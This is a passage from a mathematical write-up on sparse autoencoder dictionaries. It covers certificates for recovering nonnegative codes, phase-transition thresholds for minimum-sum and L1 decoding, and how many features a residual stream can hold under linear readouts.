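Σz′ⱼ ≥ Σ⟨w, dⱼ⟩z′ⱼ = ⟨w, y⟩ = Σzⱼ,

with equality only if z′ uses no feature outside S. To find w, Zhao minimizes a number t subject to ⟨w, dⱼ⟩ = 1 on S and ⟨w, dⱼ⟩ ≤ t elsewhere. The support passes if the smallest t is below 1. For a dictionary with 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, this is a linear program with 4,097 unknowns and 65,536 constraints, which is large but feasible. If features have different costs, the 1 in each condition becomes the cost of feature j.

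A uniqueness certificate always yields a minimum-sum certificate. Because the directions in S are independent, some u has an inner product of 1 with each of them, and subtracting a large enough multiple of the uniqueness certificate from u brings every other inner product below 1. The converse fails because the minimum-sum condition allows negative inner products. With the opposite pair D = [1, −1], w = 1 certifies the first feature for minimum-sum decoding, since the other inner product is −1, but no uniqueness certificate exists. Any dictionary that fails the halfspace condition also has no uniqueness certificate, though many of its supports may have minimum-sum certificates.

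The two certificates also explain why a row of ones helps so much. *Non-negative Sparse Recovery at Minimal Sampling Rate* (Zarucha and Jung, 2024) proves that if minimum-sum decoding recovers every nonnegative k-sparse code, then the dictionary with a row of ones appended has property C. If w is a minimum-sum certificate for S, then −w with an extra entry of 1 has inner product 1 − ⟨w, dⱼ⟩ with the extended direction. This inner product is zero for j in S and positive for all other j, as a uniqueness certificate requires.

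### Certificates for the four-direction dictionary

In the dictionary made of the three axes and the diagonal (1, 1, 1)/√3, the diagonal runs through the interior of the octant, so it lies on none of the faces listed above.

| Active features | Certificate against all nonnegative codes | Certificate for minimum-sum decoding |
|---|---|---|
| axes 1 and 2 | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, −1) |
| diagonal | none | (1, 1, 1)/√3 |
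| axis 1 and diagonal | none | (1, 0.366, 0.366) |
| axes 1 and 2, diagonal | none | (1, 1, −0.268) |
| all three axes | none | none |

In the first row, (0, 0, 1) is perpendicular to the first two axes and has positive inner products with the third axis (1) and the diagonal (0.577). For the diagonal alone, a uniqueness certificate would need three positive entries that sum to zero, which is impossible.

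Minimum-sum decoding does much better. By symmetry, the table covers every pair of features, so the dictionary is outwardly 2-neighborly even though property C fails at k = 1. Minimum-sum decoding also recovers codes with three active features if one of them is the diagonal. It fails when all three axes are active, because shifting weight from the axes to the diagonal keeps lowering the sum until the coefficient of one axis reaches zero.

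### A curve on which every small set is a face

To study how many features a dictionary can have when every small set of them must form a face, we can replace the cone with a polytope. If the halfspace condition holds, we can rescale the directions so that their tips lie on one hyperplane. The cone intersects this hyperplane in a polytope of one dimension less, whose faces correspond to those of the cone. As Wang and colleagues note, property C holds at k exactly when the tip of every direction is a corner of this polytope and every k corners span a face.

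For k = 2, this means that an edge joins every pair of corners. The triangle is the only polygon with this property, and the tetrahedron is the only three-dimensional solid with it. In four dimensions, a polytope can have any number of corners and still have an edge between every two of them. The best-known examples are the cyclic polytopes, whose corners lie on a moment curve.

The sine-and-cosine dictionary that Donoho and Tanner describe uses the trigonometric version of this curve. For d = 2p + 1, the direction at angle θ is

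d(θ) = (1, sin θ, cos θ, sin 2θ, cos 2θ, …, sin pθ, cos pθ),

and the dictionary contains these directions for m different angles around the circle. Given a support S of at most p features at angles θₛ, multiply together the factors

1 − cos(θ − θₛ), one for each s in S.

The product is zero at the active angles and positive everywhere else. It contains no frequency above p, so it equals ⟨w, d(θ)⟩ for some w, and this w is a uniqueness certificate for S. A nonzero combination of the entries of d(θ) has at most 2p zeros around the circle, so any 2p + 1 directions are linearly independent, and therefore so are the active ones.

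The guarantee does not depend on the number of features in the dictionary. In 4,097 dimensions, it covers up to 2,048 active features, whether the dictionary has 65 thousand or 65 billion.

Zarucha and Jung reach the same limit with powers in place of waves. They choose d different positive numbers a₁, …, a_d and use their (j − 1)th powers as the entries of the jth direction. The entries of a null vector are the coefficients of a polynomial that is zero at all d numbers. By Descartes' rule of signs, a polynomial with d positive roots has at least d sign changes among its coefficients. When d = 2k + 1, a null vector therefore has at least k + 1 negative entries, so the dictionary passes the null-vector test for property C.

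### What a small error does to the curve

When many features lie on one curve, neighbours are almost parallel. For example, 80 equally spaced angles in five dimensions give an expansion factor of 16. Neighbours are Δ = 4.5° apart on the circle, and the cosine between their directions is 0.995. Property C holds at k = 2.

Suppose the features at −Δ and +Δ are active with a weight of 4 each. In exact arithmetic, no other nonnegative code reproduces the activation. Now consider three different features, at −2Δ, 0 and +2Δ, with weights 1, 6 and 1. The weights of both codes sum to 8, and the two codes have no feature in common. Their activations differ by

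4d(−Δ) + 4d(Δ) − d(−2Δ) − 6d(0) − d(2Δ).

The coefficients 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 are a row of Pascal's triangle, and with alternating signs they make the terms of the difference nearly cancel. The constant entry and both sine entries of the difference are exactly zero. The cos θ entry has magnitude (2 − 2cos Δ)², or 0.000038, and the cos 2θ entry is (2 − 2cos 2Δ)², or 0.00061. The activation has length 13.8, so the second code's error is about 1/23,000 of that length. The Pythia-160M autoencoder of Nelson and colleagues has a squared error of 0.166, which corresponds to an error of 41% of the activation's length, roughly 9,000 times as large.

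The certificate for the two active features is about (1.494, 0, −1.994, 0, 0.5). Its inner product with the direction on the far side of the circle is about 4, but its inner product with the direction between the two active features is only 0.0000095. This is positive, as the proof requires, but far too small to be useful with real data.

The problem gets much worse with more active features. In 101 dimensions with 1,616 directions, property C covers codes with 50 active features. The same construction, using the hundredth row of Pascal's triangle, gives two codes with no features in common whose activations differ by less than 1 part in 10¹⁰⁰. Double-precision arithmetic resolves about 1 part in 10¹⁶, so it could not distinguish the activations.

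The same problem arises in microscopy. *Super-Resolution of Positive Sources* (Morgenshtern and Candès, 2015) studies how to locate glowing molecules from an image that contains only low spatial frequencies. The possible positions correspond to features and the brightnesses to nonnegative weights, and in one dimension the dictionary is the trigonometric one. Sparsity alone is enough for exact recovery if there is no noise, but otherwise it also matters how tightly the molecules cluster.

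Morgenshtern (2020), in *Super-Resolution of Positive Sources on an Arbitrarily Fine Grid*, gives the bound from this earlier work. If N is the number of positions, f the highest frequency that survives and r the number of molecules that may crowd together within a few wavelengths, the error in the recovered code is at most a constant times

(N/f)²ʳ

times the noise. With 16 positions per measurement, N/f is about 32, so this factor is about 1,000 for r = 1 and about a million for r = 2. No method can bring the exponent below 2r − 1 in the worst case.

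In microscopy, some of this error is harmless. Morgenshtern points out that an estimate that places every molecule one grid position off is excellent in practice, even though it gets every active entry of the code wrong. He therefore blurs the codes slightly before comparing them. The equivalent mistake in a sparse autoencoder would be harmless only if neighbouring directions had similar meanings.

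Other dictionaries share this weakness. Zarucha and Jung show that property C always gives some tolerance of error, but if the number of dimensions is only a fixed multiple of k, the tolerance shrinks towards zero as features are added. Keeping it constant requires the number of dimensions to grow at least in proportion to k ln(m/k). In their simulations, recovery with the dictionary of powers also did not appear robust, though limited machine precision may have contributed.

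### What a certificate could confirm about an activation

Suppose a decoder returns a code with 50 active features that reproduces an activation exactly. A uniqueness certificate would prove that no other nonnegative code over the dictionary reproduces that activation exactly. Anyone could verify the certificate, regardless of how the decoder found the code, by computing one inner product per feature and checking that the 50 active feature directions are linearly independent.

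Even when a dictionary fails the halfspace condition, the activation may still force one particular feature. If some w has an inner product of 1 with dⱼ and no positive inner product with any other direction, then every nonnegative code for y gives feature j a weight of at least ⟨w, y⟩. For example, if the directions are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (3, 4), then w = (0, 1.25) gives a lower bound of 5 on the third weight, even though the first two weights are not fixed.

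This is unlikely to help with a large dictionary, because w has to separate one direction from tens of thousands of others. If nonnegative combinations of the other directions can produce every vector, then every activation has a nonnegative code that leaves out feature j. In that case, the only reason to include feature j is to make the code sparser or the weights smaller.

A minimum-sum certificate is therefore the more realistic option, but it proves only that every other nonnegative code for the activation has a larger sum. Other codes may be just as sparse. Zhao gives an example with three codes, each with two active features, whose sums are 5, 0.6 and 0.33. Only the last has a certificate, and Zhao proves that when several codes tie for sparsest, at most one can have a certificate.

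The certified code may not even be among the sparsest. Take the nearly opposite directions (0.96, 0, 0.28) and (−0.96, 0, 0.28), together with three directions that tilt away from the vertical axis by the same amount:

(0, 0.6, 0.8), (0.52, −0.3, 0.8) and (−0.52, −0.3, 0.8).

The first two directions are nearly opposite and add up to the activation (0, 0, 0.56), which gives a code with two active features and a sum of 2. The other three directions also produce this activation, with weights of about 0.23 each and a sum of 0.7. The vector w = (0, 0, 1.25) certifies the code with three features. If the model had activated the first two features, minimum-sum decoding would wrongly return the other three, and the certificate would still be valid.

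The test depends only on the support, so we could also run it on the active features that a trained encoder returns, without decoding again. If these features have no minimum-sum certificate, some other nonnegative code gives exactly the same reconstruction with a sum that is no larger. We would then need another reason to prefer the encoder's code, such as evidence that its active features affect the model's behaviour.

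Both certificates assume that the code reproduces the activation exactly and that the dictionary contains the directions the model uses. A trained autoencoder's code reproduces only its own reconstruction, so a certificate for that code does not cover the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses. A direction missing from the dictionary is harder to notice, because an exact code has to build it from other features, and those features could pass the test even though the model never used them.

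## How sparse a nonnegative code must be with a random dictionary

A certificate covers one support at a time, but if the dictionary is random, we can predict what share of the supports of a given size a decoder will recover. As the number of active features grows, this share drops from nearly all to almost none within a narrow range. Researchers call this drop a phase transition.

Two ratios determine where the transition happens: δ = d/m, the inverse of the expansion factor, and ρ = k/d, the number of active features per dimension. Here, a random dictionary is a matrix with independent Gaussian entries. The theorems hold in the limit where d, m and k all grow while δ and ρ stay fixed, but the transition is already sharp at moderate sizes. In *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, Donoho and Tanner (2009) decoded signed codes with 1,600 random directions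 in 320 dimensions. The success rate fell from 90% to 10% as the number of active features rose by about 13, with the midpoint at about 78.

### Weak and strong thresholds

Each decoder has a weak threshold for ρ, below which it recovers almost all supports of size k, and a strong threshold, below which it recovers all of them. Both guarantees hold with probability approaching one as the dictionary grows. As with certificates, recovery depends only on the support, not on the sizes of the weights.

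The two thresholds can be far apart. Suppose we replace one direction in a random dictionary of 65,536 features with the exact opposite of another. The decoder now fails on every support that contains both features, even when only those two are active, so the strong guarantee no longer holds. But a random support of 50 features contains both with probability less than one in a million, so the share of supports that the decoder recovers hardly changes.

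### Nonnegativity alone

Nonnegative least squares recovers a code reliably only if no other nonnegative code fits. For random dictionaries, Donoho and Tanner use Wendel's coin-tossing formula to derive the exact probability that the code is unique.

A second nonnegative code exists exactly when some nonzero null vector has no negative entries outside the support. The null vectors form a space of m − d dimensions. Each of the m − k entries outside the support is a linear function on this space, so it corresponds to a random vector in m − d dimensions. Such a null vector exists if all m − k random vectors lie in one halfspace. By Wendel's formula, this has the same probability as getting at most m − d − 1 heads in m − k − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

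About half the tosses come up heads, so the code is usually unique if m − d is less than (m − k)/2, which is the same as k < 2d − m. Dividing by d gives the weak threshold:

ρ = max(0, 2 − 1/δ).

With four features for every three dimensions, the threshold is 2/3, so almost every code with up to two thirds as many active features as dimensions is the only nonnegative code for its activation. Donoho and Tanner's lower bound on the strong threshold, below which this holds for every code, is only about 0.035 at this expansion factor.

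The weak threshold reaches zero at an expansion factor of 2. With 4,608 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, a code with 50 active features has about a 23% chance of being the only nonnegative one. The chance is negligible at the higher expansion factors common in sparse autoencoders, however sparse the code is.

### The formula for minimum-sum decoding

Minimum-sum decoding does much better. Its signed counterpart, signed L1 decoding, chooses the code with the smallest sum of absolute values among all codes that reproduce the activation. Comparing the two shows what the sign constraint adds.

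Researchers name the two weak-threshold curves after polytopes. Nonnegative codes whose weights sum to 1 form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. Signed codes whose absolute weights sum to at most 1 form a cross-polytope, the higher-dimensional version of an octahedron. The dictionary projects each shape from m dimensions to d. The share of faces that are still faces after the projection is the share of supports that the decoder recovers.

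The first formulas for these curves, derived by counting faces, were complicated. Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2009), in *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing*, found a much simpler one by analysing approximate message passing, a fast iterative alternative to the linear program. The algorithm starts with all weights at zero. In each round, it takes the inner product of each feature's direction with the part of the activation still unexplained and adds the result to that feature's weight. It then subtracts a threshold and sets negative results to zero. A correction term makes the error in each weight behave like fresh Gaussian noise in every round.

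Let τ² be the variance of this noise just before the threshold is subtracted, and let the threshold be zτ. The analysis compares the total squared error before and after one round, once the noise has become small compared with the active weights:

- The total squared error before the round is dτ².
- Each active feature contributes (1 + z²)τ² afterwards, because its weight still has the noise and is also too low by zτ.
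- Each inactive feature contributes G(z)τ² on average afterwards, since noise sometimes exceeds the threshold. Here G(z) = (1 + z²)Φ(−z) − zφ(z), where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ(−z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below −z.

For signed codes, large negative noise also gets through, which doubles the contribution of each inactive feature. The error therefore shrinks if

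k(1 + z²) + κ(m − k)G(z) < d,

with κ = 1 for nonnegative codes and κ = 2 for signed ones. Solving for k/d and choosing the best z gives the formula of Donoho and colleagues:

ρ = max over z ≥ 0 of [1 − (κ/δ)G(z)] / [1 + z² − κG(z)].

In the inequality, each feature uses some of the available dimensions. With 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the best z for nonnegative codes is about 1.64, so each active feature uses 3.7 dimensions and each inactive one uses 0.016. The limit is about 832 active features, which together use roughly 3,070 dimensions, while the 64,700 inactive features use the rest.

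Donoho and colleagues found that the formula agreed with the face-counting curves to within numerical precision. There is also a way to tabulate it without searching for the best z. For any positive z, set

ρ = 1 − zΦ(−z)/φ(z) and 1/δ = z/(κφ(z)) + ρ.

These equations give one point on the curve for each z. Bayati, Lelarge and Montanari (2012), in *Universality in Polytope Phase Transitions and Message Passing Algorithms*, state the signed version. The table gives the weak thresholds for all three decoders.

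| Expansion factor m/d | Nonnegativity alone | Minimum-sum, nonnegative | Signed L1 | Gain from the sign constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | 0.667 | 0.766 | 0.534 | 44% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.558 | 0.386 | 45% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.365 | 0.267 | 37% |
| 8 | 0 | 0.264 | 0.204 | 29% |
| 16 | 0 | 0.203 | 0.164 | 24% |
| 32 | 0 | 0.164 | 0.137 | 20% |
| 64 | 0 | 0.137 | 0.117 | 17% |

The gain in the last column compares the two linear programs. At an expansion factor of 4/3, nonnegativity alone does better than signed L1 decoding, so knowing the signs helps more than minimizing the sum. At factors of 2 and above, nonnegativity achieves nothing unless the sum is also minimized.

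In a large generic dictionary, uniqueness is guaranteed for every sparse code only up to k = d/2. The value 0.558 can exceed this limit because it is a weak threshold, which allows a small share of failures.

### The sign constraint is worth one halving of the dictionary

From an expansion factor of 2 onwards, each signed value in the table is close to the nonnegative value one row down, where the dictionary is twice as large. For example, the value is 0.164 for signed L1 decoding at an expansion factor of 16 and for nonnegative decoding at 32.

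The budget inequality explains why. The two decoders differ only in the term for inactive features, which is (m − k)G(z) for nonnegative codes and 2(m − k)G(z) for signed ones. A nonnegative decoder with m′ features therefore has the same threshold as a signed decoder with m features when m′ − k = 2(m − k), or

m′ = 2m − k.

Since k is small compared with m at large expansion factors, this is almost exactly a doubling.

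The certificates give the same count. A minimum-sum certificate w must satisfy ⟨w, dⱼ⟩ < 1 for each of the m − k inactive features. In the signed problem, the inner product must also stay above −1, because an inactive feature could enter the code with a negative weight, so there are 2(m − k) conditions. In the doubled dictionary [D, −D], these are the conditions for the inactive directions and their opposites. The opposites of the active directions add no further conditions, because their inner products with w are −1.

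Halving the dictionary saves a smaller share of the dimensions needed as the dictionary grows, because the number needed rises only with the logarithm of the expansion factor. At an expansion factor of 16, minimum-sum decoding needs 4.9 dimensions per active feature and signed L1 decoding needs 6.1. At 64, they need 7.3 and 8.5. The saving is about 1.2 dimensions per active feature in both cases, which is about 20% of the signed L1 requirement at 16 and 14% at 64.

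### Rules for very large dictionaries

In *Counting Faces of Randomly-Projected Polytopes When the Projection Radically Lowers Dimension* (2005), Donoho and Tanner prove what happens when m/d becomes very large. To recover almost all supports of size k, both linear programs need about

d ≈ 2k ln(m/d)

dimensions. The halving does not show up in this rule because it changes the right-hand side by only 2k ln 2, or about 1.4k, which becomes negligible next to the whole as m/d grows. To guarantee every support, about

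d ≈ 2e·k ln(m/d)

dimensions are enough, where e ≈ 2.718. A guarantee for every support therefore allows e times fewer active features than one for almost all supports. A more precise version of the strong rule replaces m/d inside the logarithm with m/(2√π·d) for nonnegative codes and m/(√π·d) for signed ones. Here the sign constraint again has the same effect as halving m.

The weak rule is already a fair approximation for today's autoencoders. At an expansion factor of 16, it gives ρ ≈ 0.18, between the exact values of 0.203 and 0.164.

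The strong rule is much less accurate at these sizes. Donoho and Tanner tabulate the actual strong thresholds in *Thresholds for the Recovery of Sparse Solutions via L1 Minimization*.

| Expansion factor m/d | Strong threshold, nonnegative | Strong threshold, signed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.133 | 0.089 |
| 4 | 0.087 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 0.060 | 0.049 |

At an expansion factor of 10, the simple strong rule gives 0.080 for nonnegative codes, compared with 0.060 in the table. The version with 2√π is more accurate in the limit, but here it gives 0.18, three times the table's value.

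### Real autoencoders are far below the thresholds

If the Qwen-Scope dictionaries were random, both linear programs could handle several times as many active features as the autoencoders use.

| Dimensions d | Features m | Active features in use | Weak limit, signed L1 | Weak limit, minimum-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 65,536 | 50 or 100 | 673 | 832 |
| 2,048 | 32,768 | 50 or 100 | 336 | 416 |
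| 2,048 | 131,072 | 100 | 240 | 280 |

The AbsTopK experiments of Zhu and colleagues come closer to the limit, with about one active feature for every ten dimensions (ρ = 0.1) at an expansion factor of 16, but this is still below the signed threshold of 0.164. With random directions, a linear program would therefore recover the codes in all these settings even without the sign constraint, and adding the constraint would only widen the margin.

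Coherence guarantees far fewer active features than the strong and weak thresholds allow. A common dictionary size for Gemma 2 2B is 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions. If the directions are random, the largest absolute inner product between two of them, μ, is typically about 0.12, so the bound (1 + 1/μ)/2 guarantees only 4 active features. The strong threshold at this size is at least 0.060, which allows 138 active features for every possible support. The weak limits are about 490 for signed L1 decoding and 638 for minimum-sum decoding.

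The gap arises because the coherence bound covers the case where every active feature interferes as strongly as the worst pair, and in the same direction. In a random dictionary, most inner products are much smaller than the largest, and much of the interference cancels because their signs vary.

These thresholds are limits for infinitely large dictionaries. *Exponential Bounds Implying Construction of Compressed Sensing Matrices* (Donoho and Tanner, 2008) proves bounds for finite sizes. With a million features and 30,510 dimensions, minimum-sum decoding recovers a nonnegative code with 4,472 active features with a probability above 99.9%. For signed codes, the same probability bound holds for 3,860 active features in 31,323 dimensions.

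Their bound for every support is also useful at the size of an autoencoder. Let θ be the fraction by which k falls short of the strong limit. For nonnegative codes, the expected number of supports that fail is then less than

0.09·m²(m + 2)³·exp(−θd/2).

If the trend in the table of strong thresholds continues to an expansion factor of 16, the threshold there is about 0.05, which is roughly 200 active features in 4,096 dimensions. A code with 100 active features is at about half that limit, so θ is about 0.5. With 65,536 random directions, the chance that even one support of 100 features fails is below 10⁻³⁰⁰.

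### Beyond Gaussian dictionaries

Much of this theory relies on special properties of Gaussian matrices, but experiments show nearly the same thresholds for many other kinds. In a 2009 study, Donoho and Tanner solved 2,948,000 optimization problems using eight kinds of non-Gaussian matrix, including matrices of zeros and ones, matrices in which 90% of the entries were zero, random rows of Fourier and Hadamard matrices, and expanders. For each kind, they found the number of active features at which half the attempts to recover the code succeeded. With 1,600 features in the dictionary (512 for the Hadamard matrices), these numbers closely followed the Gaussian curves for both nonnegative and signed codes.

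Statistical tests showed that the match with Gaussian matrices of the same size was not exact, but the differences shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√m. The largest differences came from very sparse matrices with few dimensions, where some columns are linearly dependent by chance.

Bayati and colleagues have since proved part of this. They showed that the signed weak threshold is the same for matrices with independent entries of mean zero and variance one, as long as extreme values are rare and each entry includes a small amount of Gaussian noise. They believe the noise condition is only an artifact of their proof.

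Oymak and Tropp (2015), in *Universality Laws for Randomized Dimension Reduction, with Applications*, proved a more general result about when a random matrix has no nonzero null vectors in a given convex cone. The result applies to both linear programs, because each recovers a code if no nonzero null vector lies in the cone of changes that keep the code valid without increasing its sum. The matrix entries must be independent and symmetric around zero, but most of them can be zero.

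One of their examples tests nonnegativity alone. They generated random matrices with 64 columns and checked whether each had a nonzero nonnegative null vector, which exists exactly when the halfspace condition fails. For matrices of random signs, matrices with 80% zeros and matrices with heavy-tailed entries, the answer changed at around 32 dimensions, half the number of columns, as Wendel's formula gives for Gaussian matrices.

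However, the threshold for nonnegativity alone depends on the dictionary's entries averaging to zero. Adding a row of ones to a Gaussian dictionary raises this threshold from max(0, 2 − 1/δ) to the simplex curve. The thresholds of the two linear programs are much less sensitive. In the 2009 experiments, even matrices of zeros and ones, whose columns all share a large component, followed the usual curves.

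### Why trained dictionaries may behave differently

None of these results covers the decoder of a trained autoencoder. Its directions are learned together, so they are not independent, and trained dictionaries contain near-duplicates and near-opposites that would almost never occur among random directions. Donoho and Tanner note that their matrices, even those without independent entries, all had "weak independence". Among the exceptions they mention, a matrix of all ones has no useful threshold, while cyclic polytopes do much better than random directions.

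A language model activates related features together, whereas weak thresholds treat every set of k features as equally likely. If the few sets that fail are ones the model activates often, the failure rate on real text could be much higher than the theory predicts.

Suppose a dictionary has perpendicular unit-length directions for "red" and "car", and a third unit-length direction for "red car" exactly halfway between them. If the model activates "red" and "car" with weight 1 each, the code has a sum of 2. The third feature alone reproduces the same activation with a weight of 1.41, so minimum-sum decoding returns "red car". A random support would almost never include both "red" and "car", but text about red cars might activate them together every time. Adding dimensions would not help, because the failure depends only on these three directions.

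To measure how much this matters for a given dictionary, we can run Zhao's linear program for minimum-sum certificates on random supports and on supports of the same size taken from the encoder's codes for real text. The random sample estimates the success rate that weak thresholds describe. The sample from real text gives the rate for combinations of features that occur in practice, at least as the encoder detects them. If the second rate is much lower, the features that tend to be active together are harder to tell apart than random ones. Sampling cannot confirm a strong guarantee, since an untested support could still fail.

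## How many features a residual stream can hold

The weak thresholds give the largest number of active features k for a dictionary of a given size. If we instead fix k and the number of dimensions d, the same thresholds give the largest number of features m the dictionary can have before decoding fails. This maximum is one meaning of the "capacity" of a residual stream. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, distinguish seven quantities that researchers call capacity.

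### Capacity relative to a decoder

The answer depends on the decoder, and on whether it must recover every k-sparse code or only almost all of them.

If arithmetic is exact and the decoder is unrestricted, there is no maximum number of features. Every generic dictionary has property A when k is at most d/2, so a decoder that tried every support would find the right code for any number of features.

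Limited precision makes the capacity finite. There are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 active features from a million, and telling them apart takes about 1,468 bits. If each coordinate of the activation can take 256 distinguishable values, it carries 8 bits, so at least 184 coordinates are necessary. This minimum applies to any method of encoding the features, so methods that add up directions may need more coordinates.

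Other estimates count how many nearly perpendicular directions fit into a space. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) does this for transformer language models. But Shi and colleagues point out that even when every pair of directions is well separated, it can be impossible for any decoder to separate a sum of them into its components.

### A million features with 100 active

Suppose a random dictionary has a million directions and 100 of them are active. By the threshold formula for random dictionaries, the number of dimensions that a linear program needs to recover almost all supports is the smallest value of

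k(1 + z²) + κ(m − k)G(z)

over all z ≥ 0, with κ = 1 for nonnegative codes and κ = 2 for signed ones. Minimum-sum decoding of nonnegative codes needs 1,198 dimensions, about 1,036 for the active features and 162 for the 999,900 inactive ones. Signed L1 decoding needs 1,311, so the sign constraint saves 113 dimensions, or about 9%.

For the same case, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives 920 dimensions for nonlinear decoding and 20,000 for linear decoding. These figures come from the growth rates k ln(m/k) and (k²/ln k) ln(m/k), respectively, with their unknown constants set to one, so neither figure is a threshold.

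The nonnegativity constraint roughly doubles the number of features that can be decoded for a given number of dimensions, as described earlier. With 1,198 dimensions and 100 active features, signed decoding reaches its limit at 500,050 features, and nonnegative decoding at a million. But a signed feature can represent two concepts that never occur together, one with each sign, so a signed dictionary can cover just as many concepts.

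The next table applies the same formula to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions.

| Active features k | Nonnegative features, minimum-sum | Signed features, L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 10²² | about 6 × 10²¹ |
| 100 | 12 trillion | 6 trillion |
| 200 | 310 million | 150 million |
| 400 | 1.3 million | 670,000 |
| 832 | 65,536 | 33,184 |

Capacity falls steeply as k rises, because m grows roughly like e^(d/2k). The biggest public dictionaries have about a million features. The limit is millions of times larger than that with 100 active features, but about the same size with 400. The number of features a language model activates at once therefore matters far more than the factor of two from the sign constraint, and nobody knows that number. It can't be read off a sparse autoencoder's k, because the people who train the autoencoder choose k, either directly or through a sparsity penalty.

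### Linear representation and linear accessibility

Each neuron in a network's next layer takes one inner product with the activation, adds a bias and applies a simple function, rather than solving a linear program. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how many features a layer can hold if such neurons must be able to read them out.

They separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. **Linear representation** is the assumption y = Dz used so far. **Linear accessibility** means that every feature i also has a fixed probe vector pᵢ whose inner product with the activation is close to the feature's weight:

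|⟨pᵢ, Dz⟩ − zᵢ| < ε

for every k-sparse code z with weights between −1 and 1. The probe does not have to point in the same direction as the feature.

If features only need to be linearly represented, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough, because L1 decoding can recover the code. For linear accessibility, Garg and colleagues prove that some dictionary and set of probes will work if d is of order

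k² log m,

and that none will work unless d is at least of order

(k²/log k) · log(m/k).

The constants depend on ε. In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with d when the number of active features, k, is fixed. But doubling k roughly doubles the dimensions needed for L1 decoding and roughly quadruples those needed for linear probes.

The upper bound uses each feature's direction as its own probe. A feature's score is then its weight plus interference from the other active features, of which there are fewer than k. If no two directions have an inner product above ε/k in absolute value, the interference stays below ε. Random directions with entries ±1/√d meet this condition with high probability when d is of order k² log m/ε².

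The lower bound is harder to prove because the probes can differ from the directions. The inner product between one feature's probe and another feature's direction has to be small, but the directions themselves can overlap, so showing that some must overlap isn't enough. Garg and colleagues construct a working example in which all the directions are almost parallel, by adding a multiple of one shared vector to every direction and a multiple of a different, nearly perpendicular vector to every probe. This dictionary also satisfies the halfspace condition, since every direction has a positive component along the shared vector.

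The proof therefore uses the m-by-m matrix C with entries Cᵢⱼ = ⟨pᵢ, dⱼ⟩. Its rank is at most d, its diagonal entries are close to 1, and its off-diagonal entries measure interference.

- **What must not happen.** Suppose one row has 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in absolute value. At least k of them have the same sign. If the corresponding k features are active with weight 1, the probe for that row gives a score beyond ε or −ε for a feature that is absent.
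- **Rank.** The identity matrix has full rank, and a theorem of Alon shows that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must still have high rank. Garg and colleagues apply it to every group of m/(4k + 1) features. If d is too small, each such group contains two features that interfere by at least ε/k.
- **Turán's theorem.** Now draw a graph with one point per feature and a line between any two that interfere this much. Every group of m/(4k + 1) points contains a line. Turán's theorem, which limits how many lines a graph can have if it lacks a fully connected group of a given size, then implies that this graph has many lines. On average there are enough for some row of C to have 2k large entries, which is the situation ruled out above.

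### The sign constraint does not remove the quadratic cost

Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to probes with a bias and a monotonically increasing activation function. The activation function does not help, because it preserves the order of the scores. If its output is positive exactly when the feature is present, some threshold on the original score also separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it.

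The proof of this extension is for binary codes, in which every weight is 0 or 1. Binary codes are nonnegative, so a readout that works for all nonnegative codes must work for them too. Restricting weights to nonnegative values therefore does not remove the quadratic requirement.

The theorems do not give a useful number for a million features (m) with 100 active (k). The lower bound for general weights requires ε to be above √5·k^(3/2)/√m, which is 2.2 here, and a probe that always returned zero would meet that tolerance. The binary version has an unspecified constant. It is stated for k below √m, but the step that uses Alon's theorem requires m to be larger than about 4k³, which is 4 million here. With ε = 1/2, the construction behind the upper bound uses 2.2 million dimensions, more than one per feature.

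A simpler argument about rank does give a number. Scale each probe so that its score for its own feature is 1. For probe i, let P be the sum of the k largest positive interferences, and let N be the sum of the magnitudes of the k − 1 most negative ones. If the features that contribute to P are active and feature i is not, the score is P, which must not exceed the probe's threshold. If feature i is active along with the features that contribute to N, the score is 1 − N, which must exceed the threshold. Therefore P + N is less than 1.

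The squares of the interferences counted in P and N then sum to less than 1, and every other interference is smaller than 1/(k − 1). Including the diagonal entry, the squares in each row of C sum to less than 2 + m/(k − 1)². For any square matrix, the squared sum of the diagonal is at most the rank times the sum of all squared entries. Since the diagonal of C sums to m, this gives

d ≥ m / (2 + m/(k − 1)²).

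With m = 1,000,000 and k = 100, any such readout needs at least 9,600 dimensions to identify the active features in every binary code. The strong rule for linear programs, which tends to underestimate the dimensions needed, gives about 3,100 for decoding every support.

### Most inputs cost less than the worst one

As with the coherence bound, the high dimension requirement comes from supports whose features all interfere in the same direction. Several papers from 2026 show that typical supports need far fewer dimensions.

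Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes a support of k active features and then draws the feature directions at random. Interference from different features partly cancels, so it grows like √k instead of k, and order k log m dimensions are enough. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, study a ReLU readout of binary codes. For dictionaries with low coherence and evenly spread directions, the readout recovers almost all supports with up to order d/log m active features. If it must recover every support, the limit is order √d.

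Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, find the exact constant for random dictionaries and random binary codes. When each direction is its own probe and all the probes share one threshold, the readout identifies every feature correctly with high probability if d exceeds

k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))².

The first square root reflects how far the lowest score among the k active features is likely to fall, and the second reflects how far the highest score among the inactive features is likely to rise. With a million features and 100 active, the formula gives about 6,900 dimensions. Replacing the square roots with more accurate values for these sizes lowers the result to about 5,000.

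For typical inputs, separate probes need four to six times as many dimensions as minimum-sum decoding. A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions has more than enough for minimum-sum decoding but slightly too few for separate probes. Li and colleagues note that the difference disappears if log k is negligible compared with log m, since both methods then need about 2k ln m dimensions.

### Objections to reading these numbers as a model's capacity

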